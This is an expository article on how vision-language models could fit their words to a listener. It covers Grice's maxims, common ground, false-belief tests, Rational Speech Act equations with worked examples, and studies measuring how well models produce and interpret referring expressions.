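# Theory of mind, uncertainty and ambiguity in vision-language models: how to test for them and how to build them in

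## What a speaker has to know about a listener

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and direct robots, and in each case somebody has to use the text they produce. Human speakers fit their words to the listener. Linguists study this as pragmatics, the use of language in context to achieve goals. One part of pragmatics is pragmatic control, which means choosing what to say, how much to say and whether to ask first, to suit a particular listener and situation.

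Ruth and Omar sit on opposite sides of a table with three cups on it, one large, one middle-sized and one tiny. A cereal box hides the tiny cup from Ruth, so she sees two cups and Omar sees three. Ruth says, "Could you pass me the small cup?" She means the middle-sized one, the smaller of the two she can see. If Omar goes by his own view, he will hand her the tiny one.

"The small cup" is a referring expression, a phrase that should let a listener pick out one particular thing. To interpret it, Omar has to work out what Ruth can see, which is called perspective-taking. Psychologists have turned this arrangement into a test called the Director Task. Omar also has to consider what Ruth can see when he speaks. If he wants to offer her the tiny cup and says "the small cup", she will pick the wrong one, so it is better to tell her that there is another cup behind the box.

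### How a vision-language model produces its words

Now put a VLM in Omar's place, with a camera on his side of the table. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) sets out the usual design. A vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. A small connector converts these into the form that a language model uses for tokens, the words and pieces of words it works with. The language model then takes in the image vectors "exactly as if they were token embeddings", in the words of *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), together with the text of the prompt. At each step it computes

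$$p(o_l \mid o_{<l}, Z)$$

where $Z$ is the image and the prompt in vector form, $o_{<l}$ is the text produced so far and $o_l$ is the next token. The system picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters so that the correct next token becomes more probable. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that only text tokens count towards the score, because the model never has to produce image tokens. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a primer on these models, describes how the early captioning system Show and Tell already predicted each word of a caption from the image and the words before it.

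A typical training example in this format consists of an image, a question and an answer, with no separate record of what the reader of the answer can see or already knows. Captions contain especially little information about the reader. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, a survey by Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), notes that most caption writers were told to pick out and describe the important parts of an image, which leaves the purpose of the description implicit. Dialogues hold more clues, because the people in them ask questions and correct one another, but those clues are part of the text and not recorded separately. In the cup scene, the VLM receives one photograph, taken from Omar's side, and one sentence. If it allows for Ruth's view, it has to do so in the same computation that produces the words.

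### Grice's maxims

Most accounts of what a considerate speaker does go back to *Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the philosopher Paul Grice. According to his cooperative principle, people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that stage. Grice placed four groups of maxims under this principle and gave each group a parallel from practical work to show that the maxims apply to cooperation in general.

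| Maxim | What the speaker does | Grice's parallel | At the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Gives as much information as the exchange requires, and no more | A person mending a car who needs four screws expects four, not two or six | "The cup" is too little when Ruth sees two; its maker and year are too much |
| Quality | Says only what he believes and has evidence for | A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt | Omar does not call a cup clean if he has not looked inside |
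| Relation | Is relevant | A cook mixing ingredients does not expect a good book | Omar does not answer with a remark about the cereal |
| Manner | Is clear, brief and orderly, and avoids ambiguity | A helper makes plain what he is contributing and is reasonably quick about it | "The small cup" will not do if Ruth sees two small ones |

The maxims can clash when a speaker cannot say as much as the listener needs without going beyond the evidence. Grice also had doubts about the second half of Quantity, the rule against saying too much, since extra information might merely waste time. He answered that it can also mislead, because hearers may look for a point in it.

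A speaker cannot follow these maxims by inspecting the object alone, because how much information is required depends on what the listener already has. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation* with a photograph of food in which one item has a box drawn around it. "A small sandwich" is an acceptable caption for the boxed region, but a listener who cannot see the box has to ask which one. A person wrote "Eggs benedict on the left", which identifies the item without the box. They object that researchers have come to score referring expressions as if they were captions.

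Grice hoped to show that following the maxims is rational for anyone who cares about the goals of conversation, but he was not certain he could. Later researchers gave that idea a mathematical form in the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, in which a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them.

### Common ground

Grice also brought the term "common ground" into pragmatics, in lectures he gave in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. Common ground is all the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that people think they share. Much of it exists before anyone speaks. The psychologist Herbert Clark, in his entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, divides it into two types. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, such as the speakers of a language or the members of a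 profession. Personal common ground comes from what particular people have experienced together, especially conversation.

A fact is common ground only if both people know it, each assumes that the other knows it, and each assumes that the other is making the same assumption. Suppose Ruth noticed the tiny cup before the box went up, but Omar does not know that she did. Both know that there are three cups, but Omar cannot assume that Ruth has all three in mind, and Ruth cannot expect him to assume it, so "the small cup" could still be misunderstood.

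That chain (we each know it, we each know that we each know it, and so on) never ends. Clark counts 30 separate propositions in the first four levels for two people and more than 11,000 for ten, so the list can't describe what goes on in anyone's head. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis instead grounded shared knowledge in a public event that shows each person both the fact and that the other has witnessed the event. If Omar moves the box aside while Ruth watches him do it, that one event is enough for them to share the knowledge that the box has moved.

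People also add to their common ground as they talk. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) analyse a recorded exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and she says no. The man had not managed to ask her the question until she had checked the phrase. On this account, people aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, and they try to keep their combined effort low. A speaker who knows too little about the listener may therefore offer a rough description in a questioning tone and let the listener accept or correct it, which can take the pair less effort than finding a perfect first sentence. What they settle then guides how they word things next, since speakers choose words according to their common ground so far (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992).

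### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Omar's reasoning about Ruth draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use those attributions to predict or guide action. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) cites brain studies suggesting that people use some of the same neural mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, but adds that this need not be true of language models.

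The classic test of theory of mind concerns a misplaced object. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used a version with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who points to the basket has answered from Sally's belief, which is now false, while one who points to the box has answered from the marble's real location. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child followed the story.

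The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If her belief matches the facts, a child can answer correctly by reporting where the marble is and ignoring Sally. In the 1985 experiment, every child answered the control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 failed both trials, and all 16 pointed to the marble's real location.

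*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies and found that children go from below chance to above chance on false-belief tasks during the preschool years, across countries and versions of the task. When the ability first appears is less certain. *False-belief understanding in infants* (Baillargeon, Scott and He, 2010) reviews experiments that watch children's spontaneous responses instead of asking them a direct question. These experiments suggest that infants in their second year can already attribute false beliefs to others, so the result depends partly on how experimenters test the child.

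Working out what someone can see is also different from working out what they believe. Baron-Cohen and colleagues point out that a child can solve a line-of-sight task by spatial skill alone, without attributing a belief to anyone. The cereal box is mostly a line-of-sight problem. It becomes a problem of belief if Ruth leaves her cup in the left-hand cupboard and Omar moves it while she is out. When she comes back and asks for "the cup in the left-hand cupboard", Omar has to keep track of what she last saw, because calculating her line of sight won't help him.

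### Three kinds of uncertainty, and ambiguity

Omar can be unsure what is in front of him, because in poor light the tiny cup might be an egg cup or a thimble. He can be unsure what the words refer to if two cups are about the same size. He can also be unsure what Ruth knows, because he cannot tell how much the box hides from her.

Uncertainty about what someone can see can lead to uncertainty about what they mean. Suppose Omar thinks it 80 per cent likely that the box blocks Ruth's view of the tiny cup. She means the middle-sized cup if her view is blocked and the tiny one otherwise, so he should be 80 per cent confident that she means the middle-sized cup. All of his remaining doubt is about what Ruth can see, so he can reduce it by asking her whether she can see behind the box, but not by looking harder at the cups. A VLM's output probabilities alone do not show where its uncertainty comes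 from. If "middle" and "tiny" are about equally probable as the next word, the cause could be a blurred image, a vague phrase or missing information about the other person.

A request or an image is ambiguous when more than one reading fits it, whereas an agent is uncertain when its belief is spread over several possibilities. Either can occur without the other. If Ruth sees two equally small cups, her request is ambiguous, but Omar may reach for the nearer one without doubting that she meant it. If there is only one cup she could mean but the room is dark, the request is clear and Omar is still uncertain. Context often removes an ambiguity before anyone needs to ask. Fried and colleagues give the example of a cook who says "pass the knife" in a kitchen with a butter knife, a bread knife and a steak knife, where the helper may be able to work out which one to pick up from the dish being made.

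Asking for clarification is a further step beyond being uncertain. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) measures a VLM's internal uncertainty and its requests for clarification separately, and then checks whether they go together.

### The missing-ingredients claim

Many researchers think VLMs are bad at fitting their words to listeners because they lack explicit representations of the listener's beliefs, the model's own uncertainty, and ambiguity in the request or the image. An explicit representation is a distinct part of a system that stands for something, and that one can read, update and alter with a predictable effect on what the system does. In the cup scene, it might be a list of the cups Ruth can see. The list would change when somebody moved the box, and editing it by hand would change which cup the system chose. On this view, the remedy is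 to add such representations.

This combines a claim that the representations are absent, a claim that their absence causes the failures, and a proposal for fixing those failures. Evidence for one of these does not necessarily support the others. For example, a model might contain usable information about Ruth's view but not use it when choosing words.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made an early version of the claim about models trained only on text. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the text such a model generates is not based on any "model of the reader's state of mind", and could not be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) starts from the same position and proposes building a transparent record of the listener's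 state, with a layer that handles commitments and retractions.

The opposing view is that the same behaviour can come from patterns learned in training. People wrote the training text with their own beliefs and purposes, often for readers whose knowledge they had to consider. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes each document as the work of an agent who has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate and writes to fulfil it. The opening of a document therefore gives evidence of what its author believes and wants, and a model that uses this evidence will predict the rest better. Some who hold this view expect training to produce internal representations of belief that nobody designed, while others think a model can behave well enough without them.

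Both camps have to explain mixed results. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested indirect communication and found that frontier models sometimes chose a phrase that drew on context they shared privately with a partner, but were generally too explicit and often failed to account for several listeners at once. In 2022, Fried and colleagues considered it unresolved whether large models with the right context and enough data would solve such problems or whether explicit pragmatic modelling would still have a role, and they advised researchers to pursue the two approaches together.

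## How to model a listener, and whether the model must be explicit

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the basic form of the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model in 2012. In it, a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and a listener interprets the words by considering why the speaker chose them. The model starts from a simpler listener who takes every phrase literally, which keeps the two from reasoning about each other forever.

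### The three RSA equations

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build the model up from this literal listener, who hears a phrase $u$ and concludes only that it is true:

$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,T(u,s)$$

Here $s$ is an object the speaker might mean, $P(s)$ is the probability of that object before anyone spoke, and $T(u,s)$ is 1 if the phrase $u$ is true of the object and 0 if false. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so dividing each value by the total gives probabilities that add up to 1.

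The pragmatic speaker prefers phrases that would lead the literal listener to the right object with little effort:

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s \mid u) - \text{cost}(u)]\big)$$

The cost usually grows with the length of the phrase. The rationality parameter $\alpha$ controls how consistently the speaker picks the best phrase. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, she picks almost at random among the true phrases, and when it is high, she nearly always picks the best one.

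The pragmatic listener then works backwards from the speaker's choice:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S_1(u \mid s)$$

Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on the table between Ruth and Omar. Ruth may say one word ("blue", "green", "square" or "circle"), and all four cost the same. She is equally likely to mean any of the objects, and $\alpha$ is 1. A literal listener who hears "blue" splits his belief evenly between the two blue objects, while one who hears "circle" is certain. If Ruth means the blue circle, "circle" is therefore twice as useful to her as "blue", and she says it twice as often. The speaker equation gives these probabilities:

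| Ruth means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Omar hears "blue". The column for that word gives 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the blue circle. He divides each by their sum and gets 60 per cent for the square and 40 per cent for the circle, whereas the literal listener had 50 per cent for each. Omar favours the square because Ruth would probably have said "circle" if she had meant the circle.

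The size of the shift depends on the other terms. With $\alpha$ at 4, Omar would be 89 per cent sure of the blue square. If the cost of "circle" were 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than that of the other words, Ruth would use "blue" for the circle half the time, and Omar would be back at 50/50. Omar would still favour the blue circle after hearing "blue" if he already thought it more than one and a half times as likely as the blue square, provided the literal listener in Ruth's calculation had no such expectation.

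When all the objects start out equally probable, the speaker equation splits into three factors, which Scontras and colleagues match to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. The first is zero for false phrases, the second shrinks as the phrase fits more objects, and the third shrinks as the phrase's cost rises. Raising $\alpha$ makes the speaker favor informative and brief phrases more strongly, but it doesn't affect false phrases, because their probability is already zero.

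Modellers have extended RSA by adding variables for other things the listener has to work out, such as what the speaker has seen. If someone says "John ate some of the pizza" after looking in the box, a listener can conclude that he left some. If the speaker saw only a plate with crumbs on it, she may have said "some" because she didn't know whether he ate it all. Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested this in 2013 and found that people drew the "not all" conclusion less often when the speaker had less information.

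### When the speaker cannot tell what the listener sees

Now the speaker is the one who is missing information. Omar wants Ruth to pass him the medium block, which stands beside a cup, and he can also see a small block. The cereal box hides part of the table from him but not from her. He thinks there is a probability $q$ that she can see a larger block there. If she can, "the big block" will send her to the wrong one. "The block beside the cup" fits only one block whatever is behind the box, but it takes more effort to say. Score each phrase by its chance of success minus any extra cost, and set the extra cost of the longer phrase at 0.1:

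$$U(\text{"the big block"}) = 1 - q$$

$$U(\text{"the block beside the cup"}) = 1 - 0.1 = 0.9$$

The short phrase is better only when $q$ is below 0.1.

A speaker with no variable for $q$ gives the short phrase a score of 1, because it works perfectly for the blocks he can see. He always says "the big block", so if $q$ is 0.5, he fails half the time. Training him to always use the long phrase would fix that, but he would waste effort whenever nothing is hidden.

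Tuning the speaker to the average listener does not solve the problem either. Suppose $q$ is 0 for half of his listeners and 0.4 for the rest, so the average is 0.2. If he speaks the same way to everyone, he does best with the long phrase, which scores 0.9. A speaker who can tell the two groups apart scores 1 with the first and 0.9 with the second, for an average of 0.95. More practice cannot raise the first speaker's score to 0.95 unless something in him differs between the two groups.

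Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, put this uncertainty into RSA by having the speaker average over the objects $h$ that the listener alone might see:

$$U(u;s) = \sum_h P(h)\,\log L_0(s \mid u, K \cup h) - \text{cost}(u)$$

$K$ is the set of objects that both people can see. An egocentric speaker instead uses $\log L_0(s \mid u, K) - \text{cost}(u)$, which leaves out $h$. The logarithm changes the threshold in the block example. If Ruth sees two blocks that count as big and picks one at random, the short phrase loses $q \log 2$, so it is the worse choice once $q$ exceeds about 0.14. If she is certain to pick the larger block, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and Omar should never risk the short phrase. How careful he should be therefore depends on both $q$ and how mistakes are scored.

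People allow for things that only the listener can see. Hawkins and colleagues had 83 pairs of people play a game on a three-by-three grid, in which one typed a description and the other clicked on an object. On some trials, curtains hid one or two objects from the speaker only. When the target was the only visible object of its shape, speakers used 1.25 more words with curtains than without. Adding a visible object of the same shape, with no curtains, increased descriptions by 0.56 words. The hidden objects never shared the target's shape, so the speakers were guarding against something that might have been there. A speaker model that allowed fully for hidden objects matched the speakers' choices better than an egocentric model or a mixture of the two.

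### The argument for an explicit listener model

The block example shows that a good speaker's words have to depend on $q$, but not that the speaker must represent $q$ separately. A network that receives a photograph of the box might learn to say more whenever a box is in the picture, without containing any identifiable estimate of Ruth's view. The argument for explicit representations depends on how much listeners vary, how fast their beliefs change and how many situations training would have to cover.

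Listeners differ in how they reason as well as in what they see. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, found that a model that mixes shallow and deep reasoners predicted people's answers better than one in which everyone reasons alike. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* tested children and adults as speakers and found that people also consider how well a speaker reasons when they interpret what the speaker says.

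*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) simulates what happens when a speaker misjudges the listener. A literal listener picked the right image 85.5 per cent of the time when the speaker expected a literal listener, and 80.5 per cent when the speaker expected one able to infer more from shorter messages. But a listener who did reason about the speaker also did better with the first speaker, who used longer messages (85.6 against 81.2 per cent), because it had not learned the words perfectly. When longer messages carry little penalty, being explicit with everybody may work nearly as well as judging each listener.

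The argument from change is stronger in long conversations. If Ruth and Omar come to call the tiny cup "the thimble", their agreement does not include a third person who joins them later. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* records such agreements in three lists, for names that are settled, under negotiation and ruled out, which anyone can read and correct. The paper cites an experiment in which pairs of VLMs from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, did not settle on shared names for abstract figures as pairs of people do. The framework only interprets recorded conversations and does not take part in them. Its first guess was right 41.66 per cent of the time, against about 77 to 80 per cent for people, so an orderly record does not make up for weak perception.

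The number of possible views doubles with each object. If Ruth may or may not see each of ten objects on the table, there are 1,024 possible views, and with twenty objects there are more than a million. No training set will contain every view together with every possible request. For ten objects, a speaker with an explicit record of what Ruth sees needs ten yes-or-no entries and one rule for using them, and the rule works for views that never came up in training. A network without such a record may also learn a general rule, but it isn't guaranteed to.

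*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) provides recent evidence for this side. It tested 16 models in cooperative and competitive scenes, with 200 trials each. Most of the open-source VLMs did not produce non-verbal signals with a coherent direction, and when they did, the other participants failed to act on them. PCM-LLM, a comparison system with a structured theory-of-mind component, succeeded at both steps, so the task was possible. This comparison does not establish that the other models failed because they lacked the component. Testing that would require removing it from PCM-LLM or adding it to a model that failed. Vision contributed to the problem in at least one case, because the 8-billion-parameter InternVL model produced better signals when the experimenters removed the image.

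### Learning the result without doing the reasoning

*Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (White, Mu and Goodman, 2020) tested whether a network could learn to speak informatively without working through every alternative phrase, as people do when they have often explained things to strangers. "Amortizing" here means doing the reasoning during training so that speaking is fast afterwards. The speaker network saw three images and had to describe one of them. During training, a built-in model of a listener estimated how likely each description was to lead to the right image, and the researchers adjusted the speaker to raise that probability and keep the description short. After training, the speaker generated each description directly, without comparing alternatives.

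On a set of games in which people had described patches of colour, the trained speaker led a separately trained listener network to the right patch 94 per cent of the time. A plain captioning network that ignored the other patches reached 67 per cent. The trained speaker also did well on colours and shapes left out of its training, and came closest to a speaker that carried out the full RSA calculation.

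This is good evidence that a speaker need not run the RSA equations each time it speaks. White and colleagues also report results that favour an explicit listener model. A network with the same design as the successful one saw all three images but learned only to imitate the descriptions in its training data, and it did poorly on the new combinations. Another was trained by trial and error, with feedback only on whether the listener had picked correctly, and could not learn the colour game at all. They conclude that an internal model of the listener greatly helps this kind of training, and that very unfamiliar situations may still call for the full RSA reasoning. Their networks were small, so plain imitation may not fail in the same way in a large VLM trained on far more text.

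Their speaker and listener also always saw the same three images. Nothing in the game corresponded to $q$, so the experiment does not show whether a network can learn to adjust to what a particular listener sees. A network that could do this would have to use evidence about the listener to choose its words, so its internal activity would vary with $q$. The two sides would then disagree about whether this variation was distinct enough to read and alter, or spread too thinly through the network to serve any other purpose.

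*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example of pragmatic behaviour that nobody designed into the models. It tested seven text-only models with multiple-choice questions on white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, humour, breaches of Grice's maxims and whether two sentences form a coherent story. In one item, a man is leaving home when his wife points to the full garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" The model has to choose what she means.

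The small models performed at chance. Flan-T5 XL and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored above chance on all seven tasks and close to people on some of them. Their mistakes tended to be literal readings, which were also the most common mistake among the 374 people who answered the same questions. The models were weakest on humour, irony and the maxims, and text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline only 55 per cent of the time.

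None of these models had a built-in representation of anyone's mental state. Hu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the models' performance. The models may have relied on cues in the wording, in which case some human pragmatic behaviour might not need mental-state representations either. Or they may have developed a rough theory of mind while learning to predict text. Some evidence favours the first explanation. When the researchers scrambled the story, the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, with metaphor the main exception. The questions were not written to require theory of mind, so a high score does not show that a model has it.

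*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) interprets this and similar work as showing that pragmatic behaviour emerges mainly where researchers do not expect it to involve inferring mental states. That leaves room for a narrower argument for explicit representations. A model can learn from text that "Are you going out?" can be a request to take out the garbage, because text is full of general knowledge about how people talk, but it can't learn from earlier text that Ruth can't see the tiny cup, because that is a fact about one person at one moment.

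### People take short cuts

If people get by without a full model of the listener, it seems odd to require one of a machine. Some psychologists think people start from their own point of view and adjust it only as far as time and attention allow. This would explain why adults in the Director Task sometimes reach for an object that the speaker cannot see. The evidence that people reason as RSA describes is also weaker than the model's good fit suggests. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with simple reference games like the one with the blue square. RSA fitted the listeners' answers well, but so did a literal-listener model that included how likely people were to mention each object. The speakers chose informative words, but the listeners seldom took this into account.

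*High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* argues that a right answer in such a game can come from something other than successful reasoning. Wrong answers can be just as misleading, because they may come from a strategy rather than from guessing. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* describes players who heard "red" and, following a strategy of their own, chose the only object that was not red.

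Supporters of RSA reply that it is meant to describe the problem that speakers and listeners solve, not the mental steps they take to solve it. Hawkins and colleagues go further and treat the short cuts as sensible. Their model gives each person a weight from 0 (considering only one's own view) to 1 (fully considering the other person's) and penalizes higher weights. In their simulations with a moderate penalty, the best weight was 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener. How much effort is worthwhile depends on how much effort the partner makes, so even someone who saves effort this way has to keep some estimate of the partner.

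They also accept that a speaker cannot list everything that might be behind a curtain in an ordinary room. People may just take the curtain as a reason to say more. That rule only requires knowing whether the listener can see something the speaker cannot. It takes much less computation than a full probability distribution, but it still uses information about the listener, and a speaker without that information would get the block example wrong.

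### Where the alternatives come from

RSA gives an answer only after somebody has listed the phrases the speaker could have used and the things she could have meant, and the answer depends heavily on that list. Suppose the list for the three shapes left out the word "circle". "Blue" would then be the only true word for the blue circle, so Ruth would always use it for that shape. When Omar heard "blue", he would give the circle 67 per cent and the square 33 per cent, the reverse of the earlier answer.

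One can check a list of four words by eye, but the human descriptions in the colour game of White and colleagues use about 1,400 different words, which give more than 2.7 billion possible three-word sequences alone. The speaker equation requires a sum over every possible phrase, and White and colleagues call the full calculation intractable in all but the most trivial settings. The list of meanings is also hard to draw up. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025), which deals with speakers who may be trying to mislead, argues there is no straightforward way to decide which states of the world to include.

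Another criticism, made in *Looking forward* (2025), is that RSA models cover toy domains and have many free parameters, some of them hard to interpret psychologically. Scontras and colleagues concede that the value of $\alpha$ generally has no direct theoretical meaning, and that raising it can have much the same effect as adding another round of reasoning, so it may be impossible to tell the two apart from data. *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model* (2015) acknowledged the charge that RSA predicts unrealistic speaker behaviour, and proposed learning parts of the model from data. The classic version also deals with only a single utterance in a world that does not change. According to *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), which uses a newer version to plan a series of alerts during a timed task, researchers have only recently added sequences and deadlines.

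When there are too many possible phrases to compare, the usual solution is to have a language model propose a few and compare only those, which keeps the calculation manageable. White and colleagues did this with five candidates and came close to the full calculation on their simpler game. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) found that adding RSA improved the descriptions written by the language models it tested, whether or not they had first reasoned step by step, and that 32 candidates worked better than 10. However, this method cannot choose a phrase that the language model never proposes.

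These criticisms apply more to RSA than to explicit representations in general. A list of the cups Ruth can see or a record of agreed names doesn't require a set of alternative phrases, so a system can keep a separate model of the listener without using the RSA equations.

### What a test could check

RSA can be useful for testing a language model even if nothing like it goes on inside. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) compares a language model's preferences among phrases with those of an RSA speaker whose cost is the logarithm of the phrase's length $|u|$:

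$$S(u \mid s) \propto \left(\frac{L_0(s \mid u)}{|u|}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A phrase twice as long is then equally good only if it doubles the listener's chance of finding the object. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) argues that such a probabilistic standard suits language models better than Grice's theory does, because it concerns optimising a choice and assumes less about human minds. Even if a model's choices closely matched RSA's predictions, that would show only that the model chooses as an RSA speaker would.

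To separate the two sides, a test has to vary the listener and hold everything else still. They expect different results from a VLM to which nobody has added a listener model:

| Test | If pragmatic control needs an explicit record | If training alone is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Change only what the listener can see | The phrase often stays the same | The phrase changes when the risk of confusion justifies it |
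| Combine familiar objects and viewpoints in new ways | Accuracy drops sharply | Accuracy drops little, and less in better-trained models |
| Change partners, or correct a belief late in a conversation | The model carries over old names and beliefs | The model adjusts to the new partner or the correction |
| Give the model a separate record of the listener's view, and compare it with the same facts in the prompt | The record helps more | The two help about equally |

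The comparison in the last row matters because a separate record may also give the model new facts. If the same facts work equally well as a sentence in the prompt, the model needed the information but didn't need a separate record to hold it.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a VLM represents the listener's view, so researchers also have to look inside the model. If a VLM handled all these cases, researchers might find an internal variable for the listener's view that changed the model's words when they altered it. The claim that such representations are absent would then be wrong for that model, but the idea that pragmatic control depends on them would gain support. If the model succeeded and researchers searched carefully but found no such variable, explicit representations would look unnecessary. If it failed even though the listener's view was clearly readable inside it, the problem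 would be how the model uses that representation.

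## Testing whether a vision-language model fits its words to a listener

Few tests vary the listener and keep everything else constant. Most give a model and a group of people the same pictures and compare how well they describe an object, or how well they find one from somebody else's description. A model can fail such a test by misreading the picture as easily as by ignoring the listener, so the controls matter as much as the scores. The simplest tests call for a single description, and the hardest involve two people who see different things and talk for some time. None of the tested models came out after 2025, so the scores may understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

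### Describing one object in a photograph

Ma and colleagues built RefOI, a set of 1,485 photographs, to test whether a listener can pick out an object from a VLM's description of it. They avoided the MSCOCO photographs used in most earlier tests because many VLMs had trained on them. About two-thirds of the pictures also contain other objects of the same kind as the target. For comparison, people gave three written and two spoken descriptions of each target.

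Most of the models received the photograph with a red box around the target and a prompt asking for a description that would single it out. A human listener then saw the photograph without the box, read the description and either clicked on an object or reported that several fitted or that none did. For descriptions that did identify the target, annotators also marked which words had helped. Of the eight VLMs, GPT-4o (2024) did best:

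| Who wrote the description | Listener found the object | Several objects seemed to fit | Words that did not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 59.8% | 24.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, also asked to be brief | 51.7% | 31.5% | 52.8% |
| People, in writing | 89.3% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| People, in speech | 92.2% | 0.7% | 9.2% |

The most common failure was ambiguity. With the ordinary prompt, listeners found the object from 83.3 per cent of GPT-4o's descriptions when it was the only one of its kind in the picture, but from only 48.1 per cent when there were others. For people's written descriptions, the figures were 91.3 and 88.3 per cent. So GPT-4o could usually identify the object in the box, but it often left out the details that would distinguish it from others of its kind.

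The model also used far too many words, and nearly nine in ten of them did not help the listener. When asked to be brief, it cut useful words along with useless ones, so more of its descriptions became ambiguous. A speaker who knew which words the listener needed could have cut the rest without making the descriptions less clear.

The remaining failure is in how models choose between phrases that would all identify the target. Ma and colleagues drew pairs of simple shapes in which "the smaller one", "the lighter one", "the square one" and "the left one" all picked out the target, and they varied how large each difference was. People mentioned a difference more often as it became more obvious, and they slightly preferred position to size. Three LLaVA models responded much less to how obvious a difference was, and they tended to leave position out. This is the mildest of the failures, since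 the listener would have found the target anyway. Ma and colleagues measured it only in the LLaVA models.

Standard automatic scores miss most of this. Many of them count the words and phrases that a description shares with a human one. On BLEU-1, which counts single words, CogVLM scored 31.4 when asked to be brief, against 7.5 for GPT-4o with the ordinary prompt. Yet listeners found the object from only 33.5 per cent of CogVLM's descriptions. BLEU also penalises short answers, so "cookie" loses marks against "largest cookie" even if the picture contains only one cookie. CLIPScore measures how well a text matches an image as a whole. GPT-4o's descriptions scored higher on it than those that people wrote (80.8 against 70.4), but a long description can match a photograph very well and still fit two of the objects in it.

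Replacing the human listener with a model does not solve the problem. The model Ma and colleagues tried agreed with people only about two-thirds of the time on whether a description had worked. Given a photograph of several cookies and GPT-4o's phrase "a single chocolate cookie with a crackled surface", the model chose the right cookie, apparently because it was the most prominent, while a person reported that several cookies fitted the phrase.

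The RefOI listener always sees the whole photograph but no box, so a model could score well by comparing the target with its neighbours, without estimating what anyone else can see. GPT-4o therefore failed at a task easier than the block example, where Omar has to allow for objects that only Ruth can see.

### Understanding descriptions of colours

A model can also play the listener. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution*, Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) used records of two online games in which one person described one of three items and a partner picked it out. The items were colour patches in one game and three-by-three grids of coloured squares in the other. They gave nine open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 the players' dialogue and the three items, arranged in a row. The models had to answer "left", "middle" or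 "right", so random guessing would be correct 33 per cent of the time.

Qwen2-VL-72B was right about 87.5 per cent of the patches, close to the human partners' 90.0 per cent. On the grids it scored 66.5 per cent, while people scored 92.7. No other model scored above 46 per cent on the grids. Size alone does not explain which models did well, because the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA scored only 62.3 per cent on the patches.

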